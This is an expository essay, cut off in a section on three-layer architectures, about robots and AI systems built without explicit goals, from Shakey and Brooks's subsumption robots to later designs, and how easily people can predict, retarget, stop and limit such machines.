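# AI Systems Built Without Explicit Goals, and Whether They Can Be Controlled

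## What it means for a machine to have no explicit goal

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has an explicit goal when a separate, readable part of it specifies the desired outcome and the system uses that part to choose its actions. For example, a car's navigation device stores the destination the driver enters and computes a route to it. Many other systems have no such part. Some robots get around a building using a few reflexes that run at the same time. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and nobody writes a goal into those. Researchers in robotics, cognitive science and philosophy have built or described such systems for decades, and some of them believe intelligence never needed stored goals.

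Leaving out an explicit goal could make a machine easier to control, since it would contain no aim that could conflict with what its operators want. But it could also make control harder, since the operators would have no goal to read or change. Much depends on whether the machine's behavior is directed at an outcome anyway. If it is, alignment, which means making what an AI system pursues match what its developers and users intend, has to deal with goals that nobody wrote down.

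### A goal typed at a terminal

The contrast case is a wheeled robot nicknamed Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute in California worked on from 1966 to 1972. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and took its commands by radio from a large computer. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's reports. One of these, *Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes two experiments planned for the second version of the robot, each with a task and the results the team expected.

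Shakey's computer stored a model of several rooms as 170 logical formulas, which recorded facts such as where each box stood and which doorways were clear. The operator typed a task in English, such as "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". RCLK was the room with a clock on the wall, and DPDPCLK was the door between it and the computer room. A language program turned the sentence into the formula BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2), which was the entire goal.

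A planning program called STRIPS then looked for actions that would make the formula true. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain in *STRIPS* that the planner has a description of each available action, listing the conditions it requires, the facts it adds to the model and the facts it deletes. Blocking a door, for instance, requires that the robot and a pushable box be in the same room and that the doorway be clear. To check whether the goal already holds, a theorem prover combines the model with the negation of the goal and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the goal holds and planning stops. If it finds none, the leftover formulas mark a difference between the present state and the desired one. STRIPS picks an action that could reduce the difference, takes that action's conditions as a new subgoal, and repeats. The goal formula therefore determines both when planning stops and which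 actions the planner considers.

The plan for the door task had five steps: go to a first door, pass through it, go to a second door, pass through that, and push the box into place. The team intended to put an unexpected box in front of the second door. The camera would detect it, a vision routine would add it to the model as BOX3, and the program supervising the plan would find another route through the computer room. The goal formula would stay the same. For the second task, the operator would type a new sentence, the system would store a new formula, and the same robot would clear the doorway that BOX3 had blocked.

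An operator of such a machine can read its goal, which is written as a formula, before the robot moves. Replacing the formula gives the robot a new task without reprogramming, and deleting it leaves the planner without a goal.

### A thermostat, a marble and a bird

The goal is harder to locate in simpler systems, such as a thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that one can describe all of the thermostat's behavior without mentioning 68 as a goal, by saying that a switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. That seems right about the switch. But many thermostats also have a dial, which is separate, readable and used to control the heating, so it is a very small explicit goal by the definition above. A switch that the factory fixed at two temperatures has at most an implicit goal, meaning an outcome that a system's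 structure tends to bring about although nothing inside it states that outcome. To change the temperature, the occupant can turn a dial but would have to replace a fixed switch.

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from many starting points, but neither the marble nor the bowl contains a statement of it. Whether this counts as pursuing a goal is an old dispute. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose view Okasha (2022) examines in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, required a goal-directed system to reach its goal by various paths and to adjust internally when disturbed. He then added another condition solely to exclude marbles. Okasha thinks this whole line of definition has failed because no version can at once exclude the marble, single out one goal, and allow for goals that no longer exist, as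 when a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up.

Migrating animals are the difficult case for explaining behavior without internal goals. The knot, a wading bird, breeds on the arctic tundra and spends the rest of the year on coasts on the other side of the earth. Keijzer (1998), in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, notes that an observer can describe the same bird at the same moment as flapping its wings, flying, flying north or flying towards Lapland. The traditional explanation is that the bird has a stored end state, something like "Lapland", that directs its muscles. Keijzer sketches an alternative in which the long journey arises from interactions between nervous system, body and surroundings at several scales of time and space. He concedes that this kind of explanation has trouble with behavior that the immediate surroundings don't guide enough, and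 he outlines an answer without working out a mechanism for the knot.

In his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, the ethologist David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system registers that it has reached some state and may then change its behavior, for instance by stopping. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system" (quoted in *Guilty Robots*, a 2009 blog post about the book). In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal informs the behavior. Another blog post, *Goal attaining systems* (2011), gives a doorbell buzzer as an example of the first kind, the marble as an example of the second, and human planning and the thermostat as examples of the third, though Bennett would presumably not have classed the thermostat as goal-directed.

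McFarland thus reserves "goal-directed" for systems with an explicit goal. That would settle the main question by definition, since no system without an explicit goal could show goal-directed behavior. It may also mean that very few systems qualify. According to Okasha, McFarland argued in 1989 that even human behavior is not goal-directed, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations. From here on, "goal-directed" describes any behavior that reaches the same outcome by different routes and changes when someone moves the outcome or the outcome loses its value, regardless of what is inside the system.

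### Four tests

Watching a system go about its business does not reveal its goal, because the same movements fit many goals. One has to interfere.

The obvious way to interfere with a system is to block its usual route. Shakey's planner was built to handle this. The marble fails, since a ridge across the bowl will stop it unless it is moving fast enough. Balkenius's *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents* describes a classic failure of the same kind, in which a purely reactive agent heads straight for a visible reward behind a barrier and gets stuck. Getting around an obstacle does not prove that a system plans, however. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, but experiments that Okasha cites traced this to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

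A second test is to move the outcome and check whether the behavior follows. This can also show which outcome matters. Okasha uses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. When artificial lamps separate the light from everything that normally comes with it, the plankton respond mainly to light level. The evolutionary benefit is probably something else that varies with light, such as avoiding predators.

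The third test makes the outcome less valuable. Psychologists call this devaluation, and they use it to tell goal-directed action in animals from habit. In an experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers, each of which earned a different food. The researchers then let each rat eat its fill of one food, which made that food less attractive and left the other about as attractive as before. Next they gave the rat both levers for five minutes but delivered no food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001), and the drug treatment made no significant difference to this effect.

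Withholding the food is what makes the test work. If food arrived, a rat could discover on the spot that this lever now brings something it does not want. With no food, the drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already learned about which lever earns which food, combined with what that food is worth to it now. Researchers can express the result as an index, as they do in *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*:

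(presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / (total presses)

A rat that ignores the change in value scores 0, and one that presses only for the food it still wants scores 1.

Rats trained to press a lever for food sometimes keep pressing after they lose their appetite for that food. In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers used lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, to put rats off sucrose pellets. The rats ate far fewer pellets, yet in a test without food they pressed the lever as much as rats given harmless salt injections. They pressed less than those rats only when pressing produced pellets again. The same treatment sharply reduced pressing in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, so the nausea method was not at fault. Reward had trained the behavior in both experiments, but in the first, pressing no longer depended on how much the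 rats currently valued the pellets.

The earlier tests can all be done from outside the system. In the last test, researchers edit the internal state thought to represent the goal and see whether the system's behavior shifts toward the new outcome. With Shakey that means retyping a formula, and with a thermostat it means turning the dial. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has labeled the relevant state, so researchers must first find a candidate. They then need to edit it because a state may track an outcome closely without playing any part in choosing actions. A successful edit is strong evidence of a represented goal, while a failed one is weaker evidence against it, since the researchers may have edited the wrong place.

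It is unsettled how far tests of a system's behavior can substitute for a test of its internal machinery. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* observes that a maze-solver may be running a real search or just using a good set of heuristics. It conjectures that if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough, anything that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have goal-directed machinery. Formal measures of goal-directedness are attempts to make such claims precise.

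### Four parts of control

Whether people can control the system is also several questions: whether they can predict what it will do, retarget it (make it pursue a different outcome without rebuilding it), stop it, and put a limit on the damage when it fails.

Shakey does well on the first two. Its plan was a list that a person could read in advance, although an unexpected box could change the route. Retargeting it took one typed sentence. Stopping, however, did not depend on the goal. Raphael and colleagues describe reflexes at the lowest level of control that halted the wheels when a touch sensor met an obstacle, regardless of the plan. Higher-level programs could switch off some of these reflexes, but not the one that made the robot back away six inches from an immovable object.

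An explicit goal helps less with the last question than one might hope. The formula about box 2 specifies only one desired fact, so a plan that blocked the door and left a mess in three other rooms would count as a complete success. The model behind the plan could also be wrong. The vision routine assumed, "perhaps optimistically" as the team put it, that any newly found box could be pushed. Shakey's failures stayed small mostly because it was a slow machine in a prepared set of rooms.

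A marble in a bowl has no explicit goal. People can predict its motion almost perfectly and stop it with a finger, and it can do nothing worse than roll off the table. But they can retarget it only by tilting or reshaping the bowl. A system with no explicit goal can therefore be easy to predict, easy to stop and limited in the harm it can do, yet very hard to retarget. Any general claim that such systems are safe or unsafe needs to specify which of these four respects it is about.

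### Purpose, reward and goal

Arguments about machine goals often confuse three separate things. One is the designer's purpose, which is what the designer wants the machine for. A thermostat's designer wants comfortable rooms, but the device regulates the temperature only where it hangs, so a lamp next to it will leave the rest of the room cold.

A reward is a number used in training to strengthen some behavior. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, the designer normally chooses this number. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training procedure needs the reward, but the finished player can play without it. Amir and colleagues also warn that an experimenter cannot be sure that a learner's preferences match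 the ones the reward implies. The results with the rats support this warning, since food rewards led some rats to press depending on the food's value and others to press regardless of it.

Finally, a represented goal is part of the system's current state, and finding it takes something like the fourth test. McFarland wrote on OUPblog that when an animal's behavior tempts us to credit it with a mental ability, we cannot ask the designer, as we can with a robot. Asking the designer works for Shakey, but the designers of a trained network did not set its connections by hand. They can report their purpose and their reward, but they may know no more than anyone else about what the network represents.

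### Five traditions that leave the goal out

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from parallel modules that each link sensing directly to action. Its best-known advocate, Rodney Brooks, rejected the cycle of modeling and planning used by the robot Shakey. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he allowed that an observer may still speak of a robot's goals when the robot manipulates no symbols for them. Connectionism explains and builds intelligence with networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned, so that information lies in patterns over many units and no single unit stands for it. Complex-systems research studies emergence, in which a whole, such as a flock or a swarm, shows patterns that none of its parts specifies. Enactivism holds that mind consists in a self-maintaining body's activity in its world, so Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*,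 treat goals as temporary attractors in the flow of sensing and moving. Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their input and reducing the error of those predictions. In the version called active inference, the system also acts to make its predictions come true, so it is debatable whether the system has no goal or has one in the form of a prediction.

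## Robots built in layers: what working demonstrations show

Behavior-based robotics is the easiest of the five traditions to check, because its advocates built machines and ran them among people. Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the best-known ones in the second half of the 1980s. Brooks complained that earlier robots such as Shakey "operated excruciatingly slowly" even in prepared surroundings. The MIT group wanted robots that would keep moving sensibly while visitors walked past and someone rearranged the furniture.

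### Modules, wires and layers

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a design that Brooks called the subsumption architecture. It begins with a list of what the robot should be able to do. Level 0 is avoiding contact with objects, level 1 is wandering about without hitting anything, and level 2 is exploring by heading for distant places that look reachable. Five more levels, ending with reasoning about how objects behave, were proposed but not built. The engineers build a complete controller for level 0, debug it and never change it again. To reach level 1, they add a layer of new modules that can read the signals inside level 0 and interfere with some of them. They add each higher level in the same way.

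Each module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks's modules could also hold a few variables, but they were small, and every module the group had written needed fewer than sixteen states. Fixed wires run from the outputs of some modules to the inputs of others. An input keeps only the latest message, so if two arrive before the module reads it, the first is lost. The sender gets no acknowledgement of any message. The modules have no shared memory, and none of them is in charge. The messages are small numbers, and their meaning depends on how the sending and receiving modules use them.

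A higher layer can take over from a lower one in two ways. In inhibition, an extra wire connected to a module's output briefly blocks whatever the module sends. In suppression, the wire connects to a module's input, where it replaces the usual message with its own, and the receiving module works as before on the replacement. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each blocking message lasted for two ticks of a clock, and on most of the robots a tick was 0.04 seconds. A higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the layer below regained control of the motors in less than a tenth of a second.

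This is why Brooks expected such robots to degrade gracefully. If a higher layer fails to produce an answer in time, the lower layers keep running and the robot carries on at a lower level of competence. He presents this as a property of the design and describes no trial in which someone disabled a layer. The argument also covers only layers that fail to produce output in time. A faulty layer that kept sending bad commands would still control the wheels, just as a working one would.

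### Allen avoids, wanders and explores

The first subsumption robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and did most of its computing on a separate machine, over a radio link. In its lowest layer, one module turned the sonar readings into a rough map of nearby obstacles. Another treated each obstacle as exerting a repulsive force on the robot, which fell with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. If the combined force was large enough, a third module, Runaway, moved the robot in the direction of that force. A separate reflex halted the robot whenever something was straight ahead.

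With only this layer running, Allen found a large empty space and sat there until something came near. Two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. They were retargeting it in a sense, but only from outside, as with the marble and its bowl.

The second layer added two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produced a new random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid added this heading to the pushes from the obstacles and sent the result to the wheels in place of Runaway's command.

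A small case with invented numbers shows how the sum works. Let an obstacle at a distance of *d* meters push with strength 1/*d*², and let the wander heading pull due north with strength 1. There is a box 2 meters to the north and a pillar 1 meter to the east. Writing the eastward part of each force first and the northward part second:

- wander heading: (0, 1)
- box: (0, −0.25)
- pillar: (−1, 0)
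- total: (−1, 0.75)

The total has a strength of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 and points about 53 degrees west of north. The Avoid module ignores totals below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, this total exceeds it, and the robot turns left onto a course that clears both obstacles, although no module has planned a path around the box.

If the pillar is gone and the box is 1 meter to the north, the forces are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero, so the robot stays where it is. With only two layers this hardly matters, since Wander will soon produce another heading.

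Allen's third layer makes it hard to describe Allen as a robot without goals. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, this layer searched for a corridor of free space, using sonar instead of the stereo cameras the group had planned to use. It sent the result to a module called Pathplan as what Brooks calls a "goal specification", which consisted of an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Pathplan sent headings to Avoid, overriding the random ones, tracked how far the wheels had actually taken the robot, and stopped when the robot was close to the target.

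An angle and a distance, held in one module and used to choose headings, are an explicit goal by the definition used here, and they worked like one. When people stepped in front of Allen, it made a detour and still reached the place it had picked. In simulation, the group replaced the corridor finder with a module that gave out two exact corridors. The simulated robot followed one and then the other, going around a square obstacle on the way, and then returned to wandering. This comes close to editing a goal and watching the behavior follow. In 1991, Brooks himself described the top layer as one that "would select a goal to head towards". He cared that it used the same kind of modules and wires as the reflexes did, with no central component.

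Sometimes a sonar error put the target on the far side of a wall. The pull of the target and the push of the wall then canceled, as in the second case above, and the robot stopped. After a few seconds the top layer detected that the robot was idle and searched for a new corridor. So Allen escaped by dropping its goal, whereas Shakey's planner would have looked for another route to the same goal. Either approach works for a robot that is only exploring, but dropping the goal would be a problem if someone were waiting for the robot to arrive.

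The evidence for this is a few hours in which the physical robot drove around a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly".

### Herbert fetches a can

Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed, is a better test of how much a robot can do without a stored goal. It was supposed to wander around offices, find a soda can, pick it up and bring it back to its starting point. It had a laser scanner for spotting can-shaped objects, infrared sensors for following walls, a compass, and an arm with sensors. According to Brooks, the designers decided that Herbert would keep no internal state for longer than three seconds and that its behavior modules would send each other no messages. Each module took input from sensors and sent commands to a network of fixed priorities, which determined which command reached the motors.

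The modules coordinated through the world instead, with each step starting when a sensor picked up a change made by the step before. One module drove the robot until its arm was lined up with a can, but sent nothing to the arm. The arm modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to reach. Its sensors guided the hand until it had a finger on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and after that the arm pulled back.

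To get home, Herbert used what Brooks calls "a trick". Its navigation modules contained rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for going out and another for coming back. The distance between the robot's fingers determined which set applied. It followed the outbound rules until its fingers were around a can, then switched to the return rules, which Connell had designed to retrace the route. The grip on the can served as a memory that could last much longer than three seconds.

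A person could also hand Herbert a can. The hand closed and the arm pulled back as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks mentions only the arm, but the return rules depended on the fingers, so taking the can from a person should also have started the trip home.

How goal-directed was this? When someone moves a can to another desk, the search can still end at the can, because the laser and the arm respond to wherever it now is. The arm also coped with many kinds of clutter. The return trip looks different. Herbert's starting place appears nowhere in its controller and is simply where the door rules lead. If someone had carried the robot into another corridor halfway home, the rules would presumably have produced the same turns from the wrong place, and a locked door would have left it with no other route to compute. (Brooks reports neither experiment, so these are predictions from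 the design.)

In the devaluation test, rats stop pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Herbert could not have stopped in this way because nothing in the robot represented how much a can was worth, so it would have kept collecting cans even after everyone had asked it to stop. Editing its internal state could redirect it to a limited extent. Changing the distance between its fingers switched the robot from going out to coming back, but no finger position would have sent it to a third place. Connell would have had to write new rules to do that. Herbert's fetching was therefore goal-directed in a limited way, and its homecoming was a well-designed routine.

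It is also unclear how well Herbert worked. Brooks reports that it found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than a hundred times, navigated reliably for many hours, and "in one finale" did everything together. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls the robot "very unreliable" and writes that there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval flawlessly. Gat had built rival robots, but he found Herbert's capabilities impressive and acknowledged that it attempted far more than his own machines did. Brooks never says the finale was flawless, so both accounts could be true if something went slightly wrong in it.

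Brooks blames the robot's limits on its hardware, in which chips worked loose from their sockets at least once every fifteen minutes on average. That may well be the whole explanation, but success at the separate parts is weak evidence that the full sequence would work reliably. If each of four stages worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about two full runs in three would succeed. A single complete run is also not enough to determine whether the sockets or the architecture caused the other failures.

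### Following a flamingo

Some of the group's smaller programs illustrate the point about goals more clearly than Herbert does. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) describes one by Horswill and Brooks that followed moving objects by camera. It combined two poor visual routines. One tracked a single blob in the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but produced a lot of noise, especially while the robot was moving. The program steered the robot to keep the chosen blob at a fixed position in the image, and it switched between the routines when one failed. The robot chased a black trash can on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor, a pink plastic flamingo, and a grey notebook on a grey carpet.

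Nothing in this program represented an object, yet the robot kept adjusting toward the same outcome when someone moved the object, and it did so through more than one internal mechanism. The fixed image position is a set point, much like the two temperatures in a thermostat without a dial. Anyone could retarget the robot by waving something else in front of it, which is convenient but also lets people redirect it who shouldn't.

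Squirt, a robot of about one and a quarter cubic inches, is a clear case of an implicit goal. Its lower layer moved it in a spiral until it found darkness. Its upper layer waited for a sharp noise followed by silence, then drove it straight towards the source of the noise, after which it looked for a dark spot again. Over time Squirt drifted towards wherever people were most active, although neither layer specified that outcome.

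### Toto's map and its buttons

The later robot Toto departed from the purest form of the approach, represented by Herbert, by reintroducing a map. Maja Mataric programmed Toto to wander along walls and recognize landmarks such as corridors and clutter. Whenever it found a new landmark, an unused module in a network of identical modules came to represent that place and formed links to the modules for neighboring places. This network was the map, so no part of Toto read it the way Shakey's planner read its formulas.

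To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that excited the module for the destination. The excitation spread from neighbor to neighbor, adding up an estimate of the path's length, until it reached the module for the robot's present location. Suppose it arrives there from one side with an estimate of 12 meters and from the other with 20. The robot takes the shorter way, and at the next landmark, the module there already indicates which way to go. The system never contains a complete route. Brooks reports that the robot's performance improved as Mataric added modules, first with predictions of what should come next, which let Toto recover after getting lost, and then with a rough estimate of position from the compass.

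Brooks concludes from Toto that behavior-based systems can make predictions, have plans and "have goals", all without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. This seems to contradict his statement a page earlier that he rejects explicit representations of goals in the machine. The two statements are consistent only if "explicit" means something like a sentence in a central store. On the broader definition used here, the excited module is an explicit goal, since an engineer could point to it, and exciting a different one sends the robot elsewhere. Because Toto had this kind of component, which Herbert lacked, it was about as easy to retarget as Shakey within the places it knew.

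### What Brooks claimed, and what he did not

Brooks rejected explicit goals and traditional representation schemes, in which symbols stand for individual objects in a complete model of the world. But he allowed partial models, in which each layer picks out only what it needs. He called critics' claim that he opposed all representation "invalid".

Observers supplied part of the purpose they saw in these robots. Brooks wrote that intelligence "is in the eye of the observer", and Brooks and Flynn said much the same about a robot's beliefs. They illustrate this, perhaps unintentionally, when they describe Genghis, a six-legged robot with heat sensors. It stands still until a person walks through its field of view: "Then he attacks." In fact, the sensor signal releases the walking modules and biases the swing of the legs towards the heat source. Brooks elsewhere calls the same behavior following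 "cooperative humans".

In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks requires that the way a robot selects behaviors meet its designer's long-term goals, so that a floor-cleaning robot does clean the floor in normal circumstances. The goal is the designer's, and no part of the robot needs to check whether the floor is clean. The paper's criteria for judging an architecture include "taskability", roughly how easily one can give the robot a new task. Brooks's whole entry on it is "This is an orthogonal issue," though it is close to the central issue for control.

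In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks concedes that there is no guarantee in advance that useful order will appear when enough simple parts interact, but says that careful design of the behaviors and their interactions can often bring it about. His group took a rather conservative approach to engineering, adding one layer at a time and testing each before going on.

Brooks says the robots were not especially hard to debug, because anyone watching could see at a glance what a robot was doing. He also admits that it is sometimes hard to point to one event or place in the system as the reason for an action. Both claims are believable. Seeing a mistake as it happens doesn't require being able to rule it out beforehand, which Brooks listed as a problem for future research. An example would be showing that, under stated conditions, a robot is guaranteed to follow a particular wall and not get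 lost.

### Out of whose control

In the title of Brooks and Flynn's paper on planetary exploration, "out of control" means out of the control of operators on the ground. Signals to another planet take so long that an operator on Earth can respond to what a robot senses only once every few minutes or even hours. A robot that reacts by itself can adjust the force in its legs at once. It also needs much less radio equipment and no ground crew to maintain the link. Brooks and Flynn argue that autonomy therefore makes a mission more reliable, because a simpler machine breaks down less often.

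"Fast, Cheap and Out of Control" proposed replacing one large rover with many small ones of one or two kilograms each. Losing one would not matter much, so mission planners could send them into rough or unknown terrain that was too risky for an expensive vehicle. In one scenario, about a hundred of them would spend months or years moving lunar soil for a future crew to use as radiation shielding, without communicating with Earth. In another, millions of "gnat robots", each built on a single chip, would spread over a planet. They could signal to an orbiter by uncovering tiny reflectors, but could not hold a two-way conversation. The paper says people should not think of them "as machines which are told what to do".

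Of the four parts of control, the operators give up retargeting and stopping, and in return any one failure matters very little. That seems reasonable on a lifeless planet, where a faulty rover can damage only the mission. Brooks and Flynn consider robots that break, but they do not discuss large numbers of working robots doing something unwanted. Their experimental support was Genghis, a robot that weighed less than a kilogram, scrambled over rough ground and took twelve weeks from first idea to completion. Genghis shows that one can build such a robot quickly, but it provides little evidence about how a hundred of them would behave if they dug unsupervised for a year.

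### Kirsh's objection

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he reads Brooks as claiming that about 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to find a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept *red* can think of an apple as red, or imagine a white wall being red.

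Kirsh grants that one can do a lot without this ability. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. A player can often tell by looking at the shapes of a gap and a piece whether the piece belongs there, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined, and he thinks robots in Brooks's style might do very well at it.

He then lists activities that are not like this. Some require predicting how other agents will behave. Others, such as taking precautions against a future danger, depend on events that the senses can't detect. Following a recipe or taking advice means understanding a description given from another point of view. Wrapping a package means working out how much paper it needs. Language and music are largely independent of stimuli in the surroundings. Even making tea for guests requires matching the water,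 cups and biscuits to the number of people before pouring.

The point about advice matters for control. People usually give hints and instructions in terms of shared objects and places, while a robot like Herbert works with signals such as the position of its wheels and the state of a beam between its fingers. Kirsh writes that there is no reason why a hint should be "meaningful input" to such a system. A person can push the robot, block it or hand it a can, but cannot as easily tell it something.

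Kirsh also doubts that such robots could manage many competing desires. He describes a simple creature in which each desire builds up like charge in a capacitor, and the creature acts on the strongest. This works for hunger and thirst, but not for a person who turns down a bad breakfast because a good lunch is promised, since that choice depends on taste, comfort, diet and timing, which have no simple ranking.

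Brooks's group later built something a little like the capacitor model. Their six-legged robot Attila had internal "conditions" with names like *panic* and *drowsiness*. Any module could raise a condition's level, up to a maximum of 15, and by default the level fell by one unit every twelve seconds. These levels made some behaviors more likely and others less likely. After walking over rough ground, for example, the robot was more easily "frightened" by a touch on its whisker. The scheme allows smooth switching between behaviors without a central controller. But Brooks expected the number of conditions to stay fairly small, because their interactions would otherwise become "unwieldy", and he thought higher-level behaviors might need other mechanisms. Kirsh had predicted roughly this, although he would add that the other mechanisms must involve concepts.

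Brooks answered objections of the form "but it can't do X" by pointing out that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb a mountain. He added that it would be unfair to deny that elephants have intelligence worth studying just because they do not play chess. He admitted that this reply was not enough, since he did claim that his approach would eventually explain all of intelligence. So he asked for the same patience that supporters of symbolic AI had enjoyed, and in *Intelligence Without Reason* he called the matter "an empirical question".

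Toto is Brooks's best evidence, and Mataric published her work on it after Kirsh had finished revising his article. The robot could travel to a place it could not currently sense, which covers a small part of Kirsh's list. But Kirsh had already allowed that linked finite state machines might cope with a simple future, and a map of a few corridors is simple. None of the group's robots took advice, predicted what a person would do or worked out how to fit a new pot into a full refrigerator. Brooks's request for patience was reasonable in 1990, but it was not evidence that his approach could handle such tasks. By the time Gat wrote, no subsumption robot had matched Herbert, and engineers had begun to blame the architecture.

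Perhaps the hardest of Kirsh's points to answer is his suggestion that a reactive robot may cope with many different situations because a designer who did use concepts worked out the answers in advance and compiled them into the circuits. Herbert's door rules look like an example, since Connell must have had a map and an idea of home when he wrote them, though the robot had neither.

### What one good run can prove

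A demonstration is strong evidence against a claim that something is impossible. If Herbert went out, found a can and brought it back even once, however imperfectly, then a machine can do that without a stored goal, a map or a memory longer than three seconds. Genghis likewise shows that a robot can walk over rough ground without a model of its own body.

A working demonstration does not establish how often a robot succeeds or what it does when it fails. That would take many complete runs, all counted, in places the designers had not chosen. The MIT group deserves credit for using ordinary offices with people in them, a harder setting than Shakey's rooms. But these were the group's own offices, and Herbert's rules for getting home suited the doors of that building.

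Watching a robot succeed is a poor way to find out what is inside it. Brooks warned that observers easily credit a system with more internal structure than it has, and that Herbert seemed to be planning paths and building maps when it was doing neither. Toto really was building a map, but a visitor who met both robots in a corridor might have seen no important difference between them. The visitor could have sent Toto somewhere else by pressing a button, whereas Connell, who built Herbert, would have had to modify it to change where it went.

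## Comparing robot architectures: what engineers put back

Herbert's builders could redirect it only by reprogramming it, and the same was true of other robots. Around 1990, other engineers tried Brooks's method or developed rival ones, and many put back things he had left out, mainly for practical reasons. Some added memory or a fixed order of priorities, and most added a goal that a person could change.

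### Changing the bottom layer

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone built a subsumption controller for a simulated aircraft and reported the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), which Gat quotes at length. They complained mainly that the layers were not separate enough. A higher layer replaces signals inside the lower ones, so the engineer who writes it has to know how the lower layers work internally. Even a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

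Brooks's rule against changing a finished layer protects the layers above it, but an engineer who changes the aircraft has to break the rule.

Brooks had also proposed that modules could coordinate through the world, as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Herbert's designers had run into the same problem. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* explains that the robot's arm blocked its view of the can as it reached, so the search behavior would have taken over again as if there were no can. The designers let the grasping behavior switch off the others for a set time, which amounted to a very short memory of having made a decision.

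Hartley and Pipitone's last objection was that ranking one layer's behavior above another's was sometimes arbitrary, and that the lower one should sometimes take priority. For example, an aircraft that is about to hit the ground should climb even if a higher layer is steering it towards a waypoint.

This was one team working with one simulated vehicle, and Gat notes that the criticism applies to subsumption as a way to engineer robots and leaves open whether subsumption is a good model of human intelligence. But the complaint was serious, because overriding signals was the architecture's only way to combine modules. Gat thinks the lack of any way to manage complexity may explain why no later subsumption robot did as much as Herbert.

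### Reliable robots with one job

Other reactive robots worked very well. Tooth, from the summer of 1989, measured 30 by 20 centimeters and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It looked for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. Gat reports that both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing.

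Both robots had layered software, but their higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice without overriding their results. The robots' record is therefore better evidence for simple reactive control than for subsumption.

The drawback was that Tooth and Rocky III were "not taskable", meaning that nobody could change what they did without rewriting the control program. This is a failure of retargeting, separate from the other parts of control. The robots were predictable, and a machine the size of a shoebox is easy to stop. Moving the light bulb would presumably have changed where the cups ended up, much as anyone could lead the flamingo-following robot around the laboratory. But nobody could have told Tooth to collect something else, or to leave the cups where they were, because the program did not store the task separately from the method of doing it.

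Pattie Maes, who worked on robots and software agents at MIT, described the general problem in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*. She wrote that implicit goals are "necessarily fixed" unless someone reprograms the agent, whereas explicit goals can change over time and vary in strength.

After engineers rewrite a small robot's controller, dozens of successful trials with the old one are weak evidence about how the new one will behave. An operator who only retypes a goal leaves most of the tested program unchanged.

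Not all researchers saw this as a defect. Maes (1993), in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the new approach with traditional AI and says that it matters less whether a user can inspect the internal structures and identify the ones responsible for some behavior. Maes accepts goals that are "emergent observable properties" and belong to no particular structure. This position is sensible for someone studying how behavior arises, but less convenient for someone who has to change what the robot does.

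### Controller, sequencer, deliberator

At least three groups, one of which included Connell, who had programmed Herbert, came up with much the same remedy at about the same time. The groups divided the software into three parts that run concurrently. In Gat's version, these are the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator.

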